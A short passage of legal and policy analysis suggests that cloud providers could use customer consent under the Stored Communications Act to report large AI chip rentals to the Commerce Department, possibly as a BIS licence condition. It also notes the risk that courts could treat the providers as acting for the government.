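Customer consent could replace some of the legislation. The Stored Communications Act lets a provider disclose records when the customer agrees, so an American cloud company could require anyone renting more than a certain number of chips to accept regular reports to the Commerce Department. BIS could make the same consent a condition of a licence under the November rule. A customer who needs 800 chips would have little choice, and if officials pressed every provider to adopt this requirement, a court might decide that the providers were acting for the government.
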